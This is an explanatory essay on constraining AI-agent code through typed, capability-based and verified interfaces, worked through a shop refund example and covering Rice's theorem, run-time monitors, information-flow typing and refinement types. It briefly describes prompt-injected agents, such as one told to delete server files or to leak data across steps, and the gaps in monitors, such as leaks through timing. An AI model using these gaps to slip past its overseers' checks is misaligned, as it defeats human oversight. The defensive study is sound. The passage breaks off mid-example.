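# How far typed and verified interfaces can constrain AI-written code when the safety rules are not known in advance

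## What does it mean to constrain code through its interface?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model produces only text, so to look up an order or send an email, it has to output a call to a function that someone else wrote. The functions, types and permissions available to the agent form its interface, which determines how its code can affect anything outside itself. Constraining code through its interface means designing the interface so that the agent cannot express a harmful action, or so that a program that expresses one fails a mechanical check before it does damage.

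Such a check is appealing because it does not rely on the model. It gives the same result for the same code whether the model is working well, making mistakes or following instructions that an attacker hid in an email. But a checker can enforce only rules that someone has stated precisely, and people who deploy agents often discover which rules they need after something has gone wrong.

### From single calls to short programs

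Until recently most agents acted one step at a time. *Code Mode*, a 2025 article by Varda and Pai from the infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes how this works. The model writes a marker that opens a tool call, then a short message in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input as text.

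Take a shop whose customer-service agent can look up orders, issue refunds and message customers. A customer complains that two parcels came late and asks for the postage back. With single calls the agent looks up the orders, reads the reply, refunds one, reads the receipt, refunds the other and then sends a message. An agent that writes code can produce the whole errand at once:

```
for order in ordersOf(customer):
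    if order.late:
        refund(order, order.postage)
message(customer, "We have refunded your postage.")
```

AI companies promoted this form mainly because it is cheaper. In an example Anthropic gave in November 2025, agents loaded tool descriptions from files as needed, which cut the text the model had to read from 150,000 tokens (word fragments) to 2,000. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from the same month, describes a budget check on 20 employees. With single tool calls, the model had to read more than 2,000 expense items, whereas a script added them up elsewhere and returned only the two or three people who had overspent. OpenAI released its version, in which the model writes JavaScript, with GPT-5.6. *Programmatic Tool Calling* (Vaughan, 2026) dates that release to 9 July 2026.

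Current models lose little when they write scripts instead of JSON tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms on 309 tasks from a standard test, and scripts matched or beat JSON calls for 11 of 14 models. The other three, all from OpenAI, kept writing line breaks in a form that Python could not read. The tools were dummies that recorded their arguments, so the test measured only whether a model made the right calls. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two coding agents with every tool removed except code execution. Pass rates changed by less than three percentage points, and the main difference was in cost. Patel and colleagues still describe JSON calls as the dominant interface in deployed systems, though their evidence is one production memory system.

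A script can be checked for safety before the first refund goes out, because its full text already exists. A guard that inspects single calls cannot take later ones into account. As Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, an agent might read a secret in one step and send it away in a later one, with each step permitted on its own. A checker that has the whole program can follow the secret from one line to the next. Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), summarizes this order as generate, verify, then execute. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use an ordinary compiler for the verification. The model writes a program, and the compiler checks it against an expected type. Any error message goes back to the model for another attempt, and only a program that passes will run. Odersky and colleagues do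 much the same in their system TACIT.

An agent cannot always write the whole program in advance, because many tasks depend on what it finds along the way. Meijer has the model write the entire workflow before it reads any data, which prevents one kind of attack but also prevents the model from changing the workflow in response to the data. Zhou and colleagues let a running program call the model to write another program, which must satisfy the same type as its parent or a stricter one.

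Running code does not by itself add a check, either. OpenAI's developer guide, *Programmatic Tool Calling*, describes an isolated environment without direct network access and leaves the developer's application to check arguments and permissions at each call. It also advises using direct calls by default for writes and for actions that need approval. Following that advice would keep the shop's refunds out of the script, although they are the part most worth checking. OpenAI wants a clear point of authorization at the single call, whereas the researchers want a compiler to check the refund together with everything around it.

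### The vocabulary of checking

A type classifies a value. Given the declaration `amount: Money`, a compiler rejects any script that passes a customer's name where the sum belongs.

An effect is anything a computation does besides returning a value. For example, `refund(order, order.postage)` has an effect because it moves money, while `order.postage * 2` only returns a number. Some languages, such as Haskell, record effects in types, and Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a calculator agent that writes Haskell. The developer requires the agent's program to have the type `Int`, a whole number. A hostile user asks it to delete all files on the server and then compute a factorial. In Haskell, every function that touches files has `IO` in its type, and so does any program that runs such a function. The agent's program therefore has the wrong type, and the compiler rejects it even though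 nobody wrote a rule about deleting files.

A capability is an unforgeable value that gives any code holding it permission to use something. If the shop's function reads `message(outbox, customer, text)`, a script that never received an `outbox` cannot send anything. An identifier is much weaker because any program can write the same characters. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the widely used standard for connecting agents to outside systems, a server creates a shopping basket and returns the text `bsk_a1b2c3`. *Tools* describes such a handle as "a name, not a capability" and calls for servers that can identify their callers to check the caller's authorization every time.

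A static check examines the program text before the program runs, and a run-time check happens while it runs. Meijer's example of a run-time check is list indexing. Languages such as Java verify a good deal in advance but still test at each access whether the position exists. The timing matters when actions are hard to undo. A run-time check can block a forbidden refund, but it cannot undo a message the program sent one line earlier.

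A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the rule it checks. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. The drawback is false alarms, which are rejections of programs that obey the rule. For example, a cautious checker will reject `if 1 > 2: message(neighbour, customer.address)`, even though the message can never be sent.

A specification states a rule or a wanted behaviour precisely enough for a machine to check. It can be true and still too weak. Meijer asks for two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, to be deleted, and specifies that neither exists afterwards. A program that deletes every text file in the folder satisfies this specification. Adding a clause that all other files stay as they were rules out this program. The shop could make the same mistake by specifying only that every late order is refunded, which a script can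 satisfy by refunding every order.

A proof here means a chain of machine-checkable logical steps showing that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. In the talk *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, Meijer (2026) proposes that agents submit such proofs of safety with their plans, before any action executes.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For Odersky and colleagues, it includes the Scala compiler, their library of capabilities, the software that runs the checked code and, where the developer uses one, a local model that handles confidential text. It excludes the cloud model that drives the agent, which they assume may cooperate fully with an attacker.

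### What a tool's description leaves out

Most tools come with a much thinner description than a type with effects. Under the Model Context Protocol a tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the expected inputs and their shape. There may be a schema for the output as well. Here is the shop's refund function, first as a schema would describe it and then as a type, in the notation that Odersky and colleagues use:

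```
refund    inputs: order_id (text), amount (number)

refund:   (Order, Money) ->{payments} Receipt
```

The number 40 fits the schema whether it means pounds or yen. The schema's author can add a currency field and list the permitted values, but the schema still can't require that currency to match the order's. Anthropic describes a related problem with a support-ticket tool, whose schema lists a priority and an escalation level without showing how the two relate.

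The larger gap is that a schema may not show a tool's effects, since a schema for looking up an order and one for paying out money can be identical in form. The Model Context Protocol does offer optional labels, such as one that marks a tool as read-only, and client software can use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. These labels are only hints, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). According to the same post, if a proposed label is meant to be a contract rather than a hint, it should be handled instead by authorization, network controls or the software that runs the tools.

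In the second line, the braces after the arrow list the capabilities the function may use, in this case `payments`. A function with a bare arrow, such as `summarise: Order -> String`, may use none. If the agent writes its own `summarise` that also messages a customer, the compiler finds that the body uses `outbox`, which the declared type doesn't allow, and rejects the program. The type is therefore a contract, at least for code the compiler can check. But the body of `refund` may well be on a payment company's server, where the type is again only somebody's declaration, so the server belongs to the trusted base.

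Translating schemas into a typed language does not by itself add constraints that the schemas lack. Varda and Pai convert tools into functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In their printed example, all four functions return an object that may hold any fields with any contents, because the schemas specified nothing more. Their scripts run in a sandbox with no internet access and reach the outside world only through the objects they receive, which determines which services a script can use. The script can still combine those services in harmful ways. For example, a script that can both read orders and send messages could send one customer's address to another customer.

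### The shop's six rules

Suppose the shop's manager states the following rules, roughly in this order:

1. Every amount carries the right currency.
2. A refund goes only to an order of the customer whom the agent is serving.
3. No customer's address reaches another customer.
4. No customer receives more than three refunds in a month.
5. The shop pays every approved refund within 14 days.
6. The agent does not help anyone commit fraud.

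Real deployments have rules of this kind. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents as customer-service staff for a retailer and an airline, giving them tools to call and written policies to follow. It then compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. The retailer's policy requires the agent to establish the customer's identity at the start and get explicit confirmation before changing an order. Rule 3 is close to Zhou and colleagues' example that one customer's data should never go to another.

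The rules concern different kinds of things. The currency rule is about a single value, and the second rule is about how two values relate. The address rule is about a path through the program, and it still applies if the agent pastes the address into a paragraph of other text. Rule 4, which the manager adds some months in after noticing that a few customers report a late parcel every week, needs a count that persists from one script to the next. The shop breaks the 14-day rule by doing nothing. Fraud may not show in the code at all, since the text of the postage script above could be the same for an honest customer and a dishonest one.

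### Three moments at which someone can state a rule

A language's designers decide what kinds of rules its types can express. Haskell's types record effects. JavaScript has no static types, so an interface in plain JavaScript can't make a compiler reject a script for sending a message. Scala 3 has an experimental feature that tracks capabilities in types. These designers knew nothing about the shop, so they can supply only general rules, such as that no program may forge a capability.

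A developer writing the interface expresses the shop's own concepts in it, deciding whether an amount is a bare number or `Money` with a currency attached, whether an `Order` is tied to a particular customer, and whether an address is ordinary text or something that only the delivery service can open. The manager already knows the first three rules by then, and acting on them takes comparatively little work because no script depends on these decisions yet.

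A rule added after the code is in use has to fit around what already exists. When the developer adds the monthly limit on refunds, the agent's instructions already describe `refund` in its old form. The agent may also have saved old scripts, since Anthropic describes agents that save working code as functions for later use. If the developer changes the type of `refund` to account for the limit, saved scripts that call it may stop compiling, but if the type stays the same, something else has to enforce the limit.

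## Which safety rules can a checker decide before the code runs?

A checker may be unable to decide a rule even when the rule is stated precisely. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can always tell whether another program follows a given rule about behaviour, unless every program follows that rule or none does. This result applies to languages as general as Python or Scala.

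### Rice's theorem

Behaviour here means what a program does when it runs. A simple search can tell whether a script contains the word `message`, because that is a question about its text. Whether the script ever sends a message is a question about its behaviour. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it obeys a rule about behaviour, unless the rule is trivial, meaning that every program obeys it or none does.

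The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can take any program and any input and determine whether the program eventually stops. Now suppose someone sells the shop a perfect checker for the rule "the script never sends a message". Take any program `a` that only calculates, and any input `i`, and write this script:

```
a(i)
message(customer, "Done")
```

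The script sends the message if `a` stops on `i`, but never reaches its second line if `a` runs forever. A perfect checker could therefore be used to decide whether `a` stops on `i`, for every `a` and `i`. No algorithm can do that, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

The same trick works for any non-trivial rule about behaviour. If a program that only loops forever obeys the rule, then some other program `b` breaks it, because the rule is non-trivial. A script that runs `a(i)`, discards the result and then runs `b` breaks the rule exactly when `a` stops on `i`. If the endless loop breaks the rule, the same argument works with a `b` that obeys it.

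A time limit can make a question decidable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of whether a program stops within 100 steps. In 100 steps the program can read at most 100 symbols of input, so a checker can run it for 100 steps on every input of that length. Without the limit, the question is undecidable.

### Soundness and false alarms

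A checker is sound if every program it accepts obeys the rule, and it raises no false alarms if it accepts every program that obeys the rule. A checker that met both conditions and always gave an answer would decide the rule, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible for any non-trivial rule about behaviour. A sound checker that always answers must therefore reject some programs that obey the rule. It must reject infinitely many of them, because if there were only finitely many, its developers could add them to a list of exceptions and the checker would then decide the rule.

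*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) proves a general limit on verifiers that receive a program and a claim about it, and return either "true" or "don't know". For claims about what a program computes, a sound verifier can confirm every true claim only if all the claims are trivial.

Developers can instead give up soundness, as many bug-finding tools do, and miss some violations. They could also build a tool that doesn't always give an answer. It could search through a script's possible runs one after another, which would eventually find a forbidden message if there was one but would never finish if there wasn't. A shop that wants a guarantee while the customer is still waiting has to accept false alarms.

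In practice they arise because a checker works with rough descriptions of values. Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, a set of lecture notes, conclude from Rice's and Turing's results that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate. The theory of how to do this soundly is abstract interpretation, which Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* (2001), presents as a formal account of approximation. One common description is a range. Suppose the shop forbids postage refunds above £10. An order's goods cost at most £490 and its postage at most £10, so its total is at most £500. An agent writes:

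```
refund(order, order.total - order.goods)
```

A checker that tracks only a range for each number records the total as between 0 and 500 and the goods as between 0 and 490, so it cannot rule out a difference of 500. It rejects the script, even though the difference always equals the postage. The script `refund(order, order.postage)` refunds the same amount and passes.

### Writing code to suit the checker

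Rice's theorem is about a checker that must handle any program it receives. An agent's model, however, writes each script for the task at hand and can rewrite it after a rejection, as in the loop that Zhou and colleagues built around a compiler. The shop therefore only needs A to contain at least one script for each errand. In the postage example, the repair took one edit. False alarms don't help an attacker who controls the model, because only scripts in A run and all of them obey the rule.

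Type systems have relied on this for decades. A compiler checks whether a program's text follows the typing rules, which is decidable in most typed languages, rather than whether the program would ever add a number to a name. The language's designers prove once that any program that follows the rules is free of this error. Programmers accept that the compiler occasionally rejects a harmless program, and they write it another way.

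The code's writer can also supply information that the checker would struggle to find. Cousot and colleagues compare a verifier, which checks a given claim, with an analyser, which must produce the claim itself. Any analyser can be converted mechanically into a verifier of equal strength, but no general procedure does the reverse when there are infinitely many possible claims. A model that annotates its script with types or claims therefore does the harder part of the work. Meijer goes further and proposes that agents submit proofs with their plans.

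Sometimes the writer has no argument that would satisfy the checker, for instance because the amount comes from an outside service. The script can then include a test:

```
if amount <= 10:
    refund(order, amount)
```

A checker that takes the test into account accepts this, because the second line runs only when the amount is within the limit. The amount is tested at run time, and the static check establishes only that the script can't skip the test. The script may therefore fail halfway through, with some refunds already paid.

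### Safety and liveness

How hard a rule is to enforce also depends on what it takes to break it. A run of a program is a sequence of events such as reads, refunds and messages. A safety property, which is a narrower notion than a safety rule in the ordinary sense, is always broken by some definite point in the run, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a property as the set S of runs that it allows. S is a safety property if every run outside S begins with a finite sequence of events that no run in S begins with. For example, "no network message after reading a file" is a safety property because a run that sends such a message has broken the rule however it continues.

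A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, with no deadline. Any finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. For example, "every request eventually gets a response" is a liveness property because an unanswered request can still be answered later. Any rule that judges each run separately is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

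*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program's steps and can do nothing except stop it can enforce only safety properties. This follows from three conditions that the rule has to meet. It has to judge each run by itself, because the monitor sees only one run. It can't allow an unacceptable opening on the chance that later steps will make up for it, because the program might end there. And it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

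In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has just paid a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the program deliver, because the program may halt, and a halted program takes no actions for the monitor to block.

A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce every safety property. For example, the rule that nobody waits for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, because any violation shows at a definite moment. But stopping the program can't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. Stopping would work if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

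Monitors of this kind do make it easier to add rules later. Two of them running side by side enforce both of their rules, so a manager can add a second monitor without redesigning the first.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues compare three ways of enforcing a rule: checking the program in advance, monitoring it as it runs, and rewriting it before it runs. A static check can enforce exactly the decidable rules. For any other rule, it has to enforce a stricter rule that is decidable. For example, if the rule is that a program must eventually stop, the check could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps.

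A monitor that watches a program run can enforce more rules than a checker that must decide beforehand. No checker can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will ever write to the part of a disk that starts the computer, but a monitor can wait until the program is about to do so and stop it. In the model that Hamlen and colleagues use, the monitor can also read the program's text, so it can perform any static check at the start of the run. Static checks are still useful because they add no delay while the program runs and find the problem before there is anything to undo. A checker that reads source code may also have information that a monitor of the compiled program lacks.

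A monitor can also detect a violation too late to prevent harm. Suppose a service lends out a resource that it can't take back by force. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program, so the rule is that no program may use the resource after signaling. The monitor will detect a later use, but by then two programs have the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict, when the program signals, whether it will ever use the resource again, which amounts to solving the halting problem.

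A rewriter must produce a program that always obeys the rule and, if the original program already obeyed it, behaves equivalently to the original. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a folder containing a file whose existence is secret. A program obeys the rule if it behaves just as it would without the file. No monitor can enforce this rule, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that every listing of the folder omits the file. This change prevents programs from reacting to the file and doesn't affect those that already ignored it.

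The rewriter never determines which programs would have broken the rule, and a well-designed interface can avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem in the same way. If the shop's `ordersOf` function returns only the orders of the customer the agent is serving, a script that requests someone else's orders gets none, and nobody has to work out in advance whether it would request them. But no rewriter can enforce the rule that a program must stop on at least one input, if programs count as equivalent when they stop on the same inputs.

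### Rules that compare runs

The secret-file rule is about what a program reveals, and rules of that kind need a definition that compares runs. The standard one is noninterference. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, divide a program's values into secret ("high") and public ("low"). A program C is noninterfering if, for all starting states s₁ and s₂,

```
s₁ =L s₂   implies   C(s₁) ≈L C(s₂)
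```

The left side means the two states agree on every public value, though their secrets may differ. The right side means someone who sees only the public results cannot tell the two runs apart.

In the shop, a neighbour's address is secret and whatever the agent sends to the customer is public. Here is a script that leaks:

```
reply = "We have refunded your postage."
if neighbour.address.country == "France":
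    reply = "Your postage is refunded."
message(customer, reply)
```

If the script runs once with a neighbour in France and once with a neighbour in Spain, only a secret differs between the runs, but the customer gets different wording. A customer who has seen the script therefore learns whether the neighbour lives in France.

Suppose a monitor watches only the Spanish run. The script reads the address, skips the assignment and sends a fixed sentence that contains nothing from the address. A harmless script could read the address, ignore it and send the same sentence. Both scripts would produce the same record, so no one could tell from the record which one ran. The Spanish run is a leak only because the script would have sent a different message to a customer with a French neighbour. Stopping the script in the French case doesn't help, because the missing message also reveals the country.

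A run-time system can cautiously treat everything after a test on a secret as secret, and the Haskell library LIO does roughly this. Schneider observes that a monitor said to prevent information flow actually enforces some stricter rule. The drawback of this caution is label creep, Sabelfeld and Myers's term for when more and more data is marked secret, until the program can hardly send anything.

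Clarkson and Schneider call rules of this wider kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a program satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a program satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of those sets. Secrecy is one example. A promised average response time over all runs is another, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

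Removing some of a program's possible runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. For example, a program that randomly chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit has the same possible outputs, 0 and 1, whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit has only runs that the original could also have had, but it reveals the secret.

### A harmless program that flow typing rejects

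A compiler can do better than a monitor here because it can check both branches of a test. In the type system that Sabelfeld and Myers describe, each variable has a label, and two main rules govern assignments. A public variable may receive only values computed from public variables, and the program may not assign to public variables inside a branch that depends on a secret. Public assignments are allowed again once the branches rejoin, which avoids much of the label creep. Every program that passes is noninterfering. The leaking script breaks the second rule, so the compiler rejects it whichever country the neighbour lives in.

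The same rule rejects this script:

```
if neighbour.address.country == "France":
    reply = "Thank you."
else:
    reply = "Thank you."
message(customer, reply)
```

Any two runs that differ only in the neighbour's address send the same message, so the script is noninterfering. But if `reply` is public, both assignments break the second rule. If `reply` is secret, the last line breaks the first rule by sending a secret value to the customer. So the script is in P but not in A, whichever label `reply` has.

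A more sophisticated checker could detect that the two branches are identical. It would still fail on a script that computes the same sentence in two different ways, and whether two calculations always agree is undecidable in general. An AI agent can easily avoid the problem by assigning `reply` once, before the test, or by dropping the test.

A more precise method, self-composition, places a second copy of the script after the first and renames every variable in the second copy, so that `reply` becomes `reply'`. The task is then to prove that if the public inputs of the two copies start out equal, their public outputs end up equal, whatever the secrets were. This is an ordinary safety property of the doubled program. In the example, `reply` and `reply'` both end up as "Thank you.", so the proof is immediate. Clarkson and Schneider generalise the method to any rule whose violations can always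 be exposed by at most k finite runs. Such a rule reduces to a safety property of k copies of the program. A person or a tool still has to find the proof, which takes most of the effort for harder programs.

A monitor can't get the same result by running a second copy of the program alongside the first with a different secret. Hamlen and colleagues point out that two runs can be equivalent overall without matching step for step, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely for one copy to catch up.

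Noninterference also protects only against leaks through what the observer is assumed to see. Sabelfeld and Myers list other channels through which a program can leak information, including how long it takes, whether it stops and how much power it draws. A script that sends everyone the same message but takes a minute longer for French addresses would pass the type system above, even though a customer could learn the country by timing it.

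### Where the shop's six rules fall

| Rule | Kind | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Every amount has the right currency | Safety property | A static check of a stricter rule about types |
| Refunds go only to the customer's own orders | Safety property | A static check, a monitor, or an interface that returns no other orders |
| No address reaches another customer | Hyperproperty | A static flow check, or a monitor that enforces something stricter |
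| At most three refunds a month | Safety property of the shop's whole history | A monitor that sees every refund |
| Approved refunds are paid within 14 days | Safety property that depends on a clock | Something that can make payments itself |
| No help with fraud | Not yet a property of programs | Nothing, until someone restates it |

The monthly limit is easy to monitor in principle, since the bad event is a fourth refund, but detecting it requires a record of the earlier three. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a mechanism that lacks computing power from one that cannot observe the relevant events, and a checker that reads only one script has the second limitation. It might prove that this script pays at most one refund, but the earlier three may have come from scripts that ran last week.

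The 14-day rule resembles Schneider's waiting-time example. The deadline makes it a safety property; "the shop eventually pays" would be a liveness property. Stopping a script does not help in either case. A monitor that can add actions as well as block them could issue an unpaid refund itself on the thirteenth day, provided the payment company's server is working.

A clear formal rule can still fail to match what its author meant. Schneider notes that the rule "no message after reading a file" works as intended only if the formal event `Send` covers every way the system can send a message, and some of those ways may be deep in the software. Someone can list them all with enough work.

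Fraud is harder because no list of program events would fully define it. The postage script can be the same for an honest customer and for one who intercepted the parcel and faked the delay. If the shop's records show both parcels as late, the events when the script runs are also the same, because the only difference between the two cases is outside the computer. Schneider defines a policy as a yes-or-no test on sets of runs, and since the sets of runs are identical here, any such test must have the same result for both customers.

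The manager can replace the rule with one based on what the shop's software can observe, such as forbidding a refund when the courier's scan contradicts the claim. That rule is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it before any money moves. But even a perfect checker would allow some fraudulent claims that agree with the scan and block some honest ones that contradict it.

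## How can a type carry a rule that the language's designers never foresaw?

The developer of the shop's library can define new types that fit together only in the ways the shop's rules allow, and the compiler checks them as it checks any other type. Code that breaks the rules about currency or ownership can then cause a type error, even though no mainstream programming language has a built-in notion of a refund. Most typed languages support the simpler versions of this technique. The more expressive versions need a logic solver or a proof and take more work to write and change.

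### A type for each currency

To keep pounds and yen apart, the developer can add a currency label to the type of an amount:

```
add     : (Money[C], Money[C]) -> Money[C]
convert : (Money[C], Rate[C, D]) -> Money[D]
refund  : (Order[C], Money[C]) ->{payments} Receipt
```

`C` and `D` can each stand for any currency, but each letter stands for the same currency throughout a line. A script can call `refund(order, order.postage)` on any order, because an order and its postage share a currency label. Adding pounds to yen fails to compile, and so does refunding pounds on a yen order. This enforces the shop's first rule. The labels need not slow the program down, because the compiler can discard them after checking.

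The compiler also rejects some harmless scripts. Suppose an agent writes a script to give a £5 goodwill refund on an order it has just looked up. The compiler cannot determine the order's currency in advance, so the script must first check that it is pounds, even if this customer has always paid in pounds. Physical units take more work than currencies, because dividing metres by seconds has to produce a new unit. F# has this arithmetic built in, but library authors in many other languages have to imitate it.

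A label is only as reliable as the code that attaches it. If the program that imports a supplier's price list labels yen as pounds, every later check will pass.

### Values that only one module can create

To limit refunds to the customer's own orders, it is not enough for `ordersOf` to return no others if a script can also build an `Order` from a number it found in an email. An abstract type closes this route, because the function that creates its values is private to one module:

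```
type OwnOrder[S]              // private constructor
ordersOf : Session[S] ->{records} List[OwnOrder[S]]
refund   : (Session[S], OwnOrder[S], Money) ->{payments} Receipt
```

`S` labels one conversation. The login code creates the session after identifying the customer. Only `ordersOf` produces values of type `OwnOrder`, so any such value a script holds must have come from that lookup. The label stops a program that handles two conversations at once from refunding one customer's order in the other's session.

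Most of the effort goes into designing the module. Code outside it can use an `OwnOrder` only through the module's functions, so the developer has to anticipate what scripts will need. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (Domínguez and Spiwack, 2025) describes the same burden in a library for writing compilers. The library's developers had to design a sufficient set of operations in advance, and somebody has to trust the code for all of them.

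### Steps in order, and things to use once

Some rules concern the order of events, such as the τ-bench retailer's rule that the customer must confirm a change first. With typestate, an object's type records which step of a procedure it has reached:

```
draft : (OwnOrder[S], Money) -> Refund[Draft]
ask   : Refund[Draft] ->{chat} Option[Refund[Confirmed]]
pay   : Refund[Confirmed] ->{payments} Receipt
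```

The script `pay(draft(order, amount))` doesn't compile, because `pay` accepts only confirmed refunds. `ask` returns an `Option`, which is empty if the customer refuses. `ask` has to question the customer itself, since an agent could otherwise skip the conversation and declare the refund confirmed.

Typestate alone doesn't stop a script from paying the same refund twice. After `pay(r)`, the script still holds `r`, whose type is still `Refund[Confirmed]`, so it can call `pay(r)` again. Affine types allow a program to use a value at most once, so if `Refund[Confirmed]` is affine, the second payment is a type error. Linear types are stricter and require exactly one use. If `Refund[Confirmed]` is linear, the type checker also rejects a script that can reach its end without paying. This helps a little with the shop's 14-day rule, although a script can still crash before it pays.

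The popular language Rust has a version of affine types. *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (Ferdowsi, 2023) reviews studies which found that Rust largely delivers the safety and speed it promises, but that its ownership rules are hard to learn and discourage adoption. *Can Advanced Type Systems Be Usable?* (2020) is more encouraging. It compared programmers using Obsidian, a blockchain language with typestate and linear assets, with others using Solidity, the standard language for such programs. The median Obsidian participant completed 67% of the tasks, while the median Solidity participant completed none. But some Obsidian participants lost the types' protection by misusing `disown`, an escape hatch that gives up an asset without passing it to anyone.

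### Refinement types

A refinement type attaches a logical condition to an ordinary type. The previous section's limit of £10 on postage refunds becomes:

```
Order  = {total, goods, postage |
          total == goods + postage && postage <= 10}
refund : (Order, {a : Money | a <= 10}) ->{payments} Receipt
```

When a script calls `refund(order, order.total - order.goods)`, the checker must prove that the difference is at most 10 for every order that meets the condition. To look for a counterexample, it uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver finds none, so the script passes, although the range-based checker rejected it.

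The ownership rule takes the form `{o : Order | o.customer == c}`, and a script can satisfy it with an ordinary `if` that compares `o.customer` with `c`. No module has to supply the comparison, so the developer needs to anticipate less.

*An Introduction to Liquid Haskell* (2017) explains that the conditions must belong to a decidable logic that solvers support. Liquid Haskell, the most mature tool of this kind, reads them from special comments in Haskell code.

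Refinement types are more expressive than labels in some ways, but they can miss errors that an abstract type prevents. Domínguez and Spiwack found an example in a routine compiler task, replacing a variable with an expression. If a function ignores its argument `x` and returns `y`, and the compiler replaces `y` with an outside variable also named `x`, the function will return its argument instead of the outside variable. To avoid this, the compiler should first rename the argument whenever its name is already in use.

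Domínguez and Spiwack wrote a refinement type that let the result refer only to variables from a permitted set. When they left out the renaming step, Liquid Haskell reported no error, because the faulty result still used only permitted names. The missing rule concerned the order of operations, since code must test each name before adding it to the set. They enforced this rule with an abstract type that provides a single function to test a name and replace it if necessary.

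### What refinement types cost in practice

*TickTock* (Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of refinement types in Rust. It applies Flux, a refinement type checker, to the kernel of Tock, an operating system that runs in security chips from Google and Microsoft. The proof shows that no application can reach memory that belongs to the kernel or to another application. It took 3,603 lines of specification for 22,131 lines of Rust. More than half of the specification describes what the processor's instructions do, and the kernel itself needed only 562 lines for 12,434 lines of code.

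At first the team could not state the rule. The function that allocated memory calculated where an application's memory ended and the kernel's began, but it returned only a starting point and a total size, so its type could not include either boundary. Once the team changed it to return both boundaries, Flux rejected the function.

The rejection was justified. The hardware can open memory only in blocks of fixed sizes, so an application could receive slightly more than it requested, and the excess could include the start of the kernel's memory. Tock's developers had anticipated this overlap and added a check, but it did not cover every case. The team needed many hours to diagnose the problem, and in total it found six bugs that broke isolation.

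The team marked 125 of 2,581 functions as trusted, so Flux accepts their declared types without checking their code. Fourteen of these are trusted because of the solvers' limits. For example, two leading solvers hung on proving that every power of two from 8 upwards is a multiple of 8. The team proved such facts separately in Lean, a proof assistant. They also redesigned the memory interface, which cut the time to check the kernel from more than five minutes to 36 seconds. Checking the interrupt code took another two and a half minutes.

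Annotations inside functions can be a smaller problem than the specifications themselves. *Flux* (Lehmann, Geller and colleagues, 2022) compares the Flux verifier with Prusti, another verifier for Rust, on small programs and parts of a security library. Prusti needed extra annotations amounting to 9% of the code on average and 24% at worst. Flux needed none because it inferred the conditions on loops, but it still needed specifications.

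Liquid Haskell has been harder to use. Domínguez and Spiwack ran into 18 bugs and usability problems in the tools. One of their examples took three minutes to check, although the solver ran for only 11 seconds of that time. A bug prevented the tool from checking one important function, so they used the keyword `assume`, which makes Liquid Haskell accept a declared type without verifying it.

Gamboa, Reese and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed 19 developers for *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, 12 of them new to Liquid Haskell. Twelve of the 19 said they had to write their Haskell differently to suit the checker. One experienced user had a project that took about five hours to verify, and another had seen the solver loop forever. All seven experienced users complained about error messages. One described getting the message "5 is not less than 4" with no indication of what in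 the program was at fault. The researchers did not design the study to measure how common these problems are.

Where the developer puts a condition also matters a lot. Domínguez and Spiwack left one of their most complicated functions without a refinement until almost the end of the project, and it worked alongside the refined functions. But when one of Gamboa and colleagues' participants added a property to a data structure in a finished program, every line that used the structure stopped passing verification.

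### Dependent types

Dependent types remove the restriction to decidable conditions. In languages such as Agda, Rocq and Lean, any property that the programmer can state in the language's logic can serve as a type, and a value of that type is a proof of the property:

```
refund : (c : Customer) -> (o : Order) -> (a : Money)
         -> BelongsTo o c -> a ≤ o.postage -> Receipt
```

The last two inputs are proofs, one that the order belongs to the customer and one that the amount does not exceed the postage. The compiler only checks them, so whoever writes the script has to supply them. The developer can also demand much harder proofs, such as that a sorting function returns the same items in sorted order for every possible list.

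Backx, Juhošová and colleagues (2026), in *Programs and Proofs in Practice*, interviewed 12 users of these languages and watched them work. They asked some of them to write a program that decides whether a new number keeps a partly filled Sudoku valid. Several experienced users began by building the rules into the type:

```
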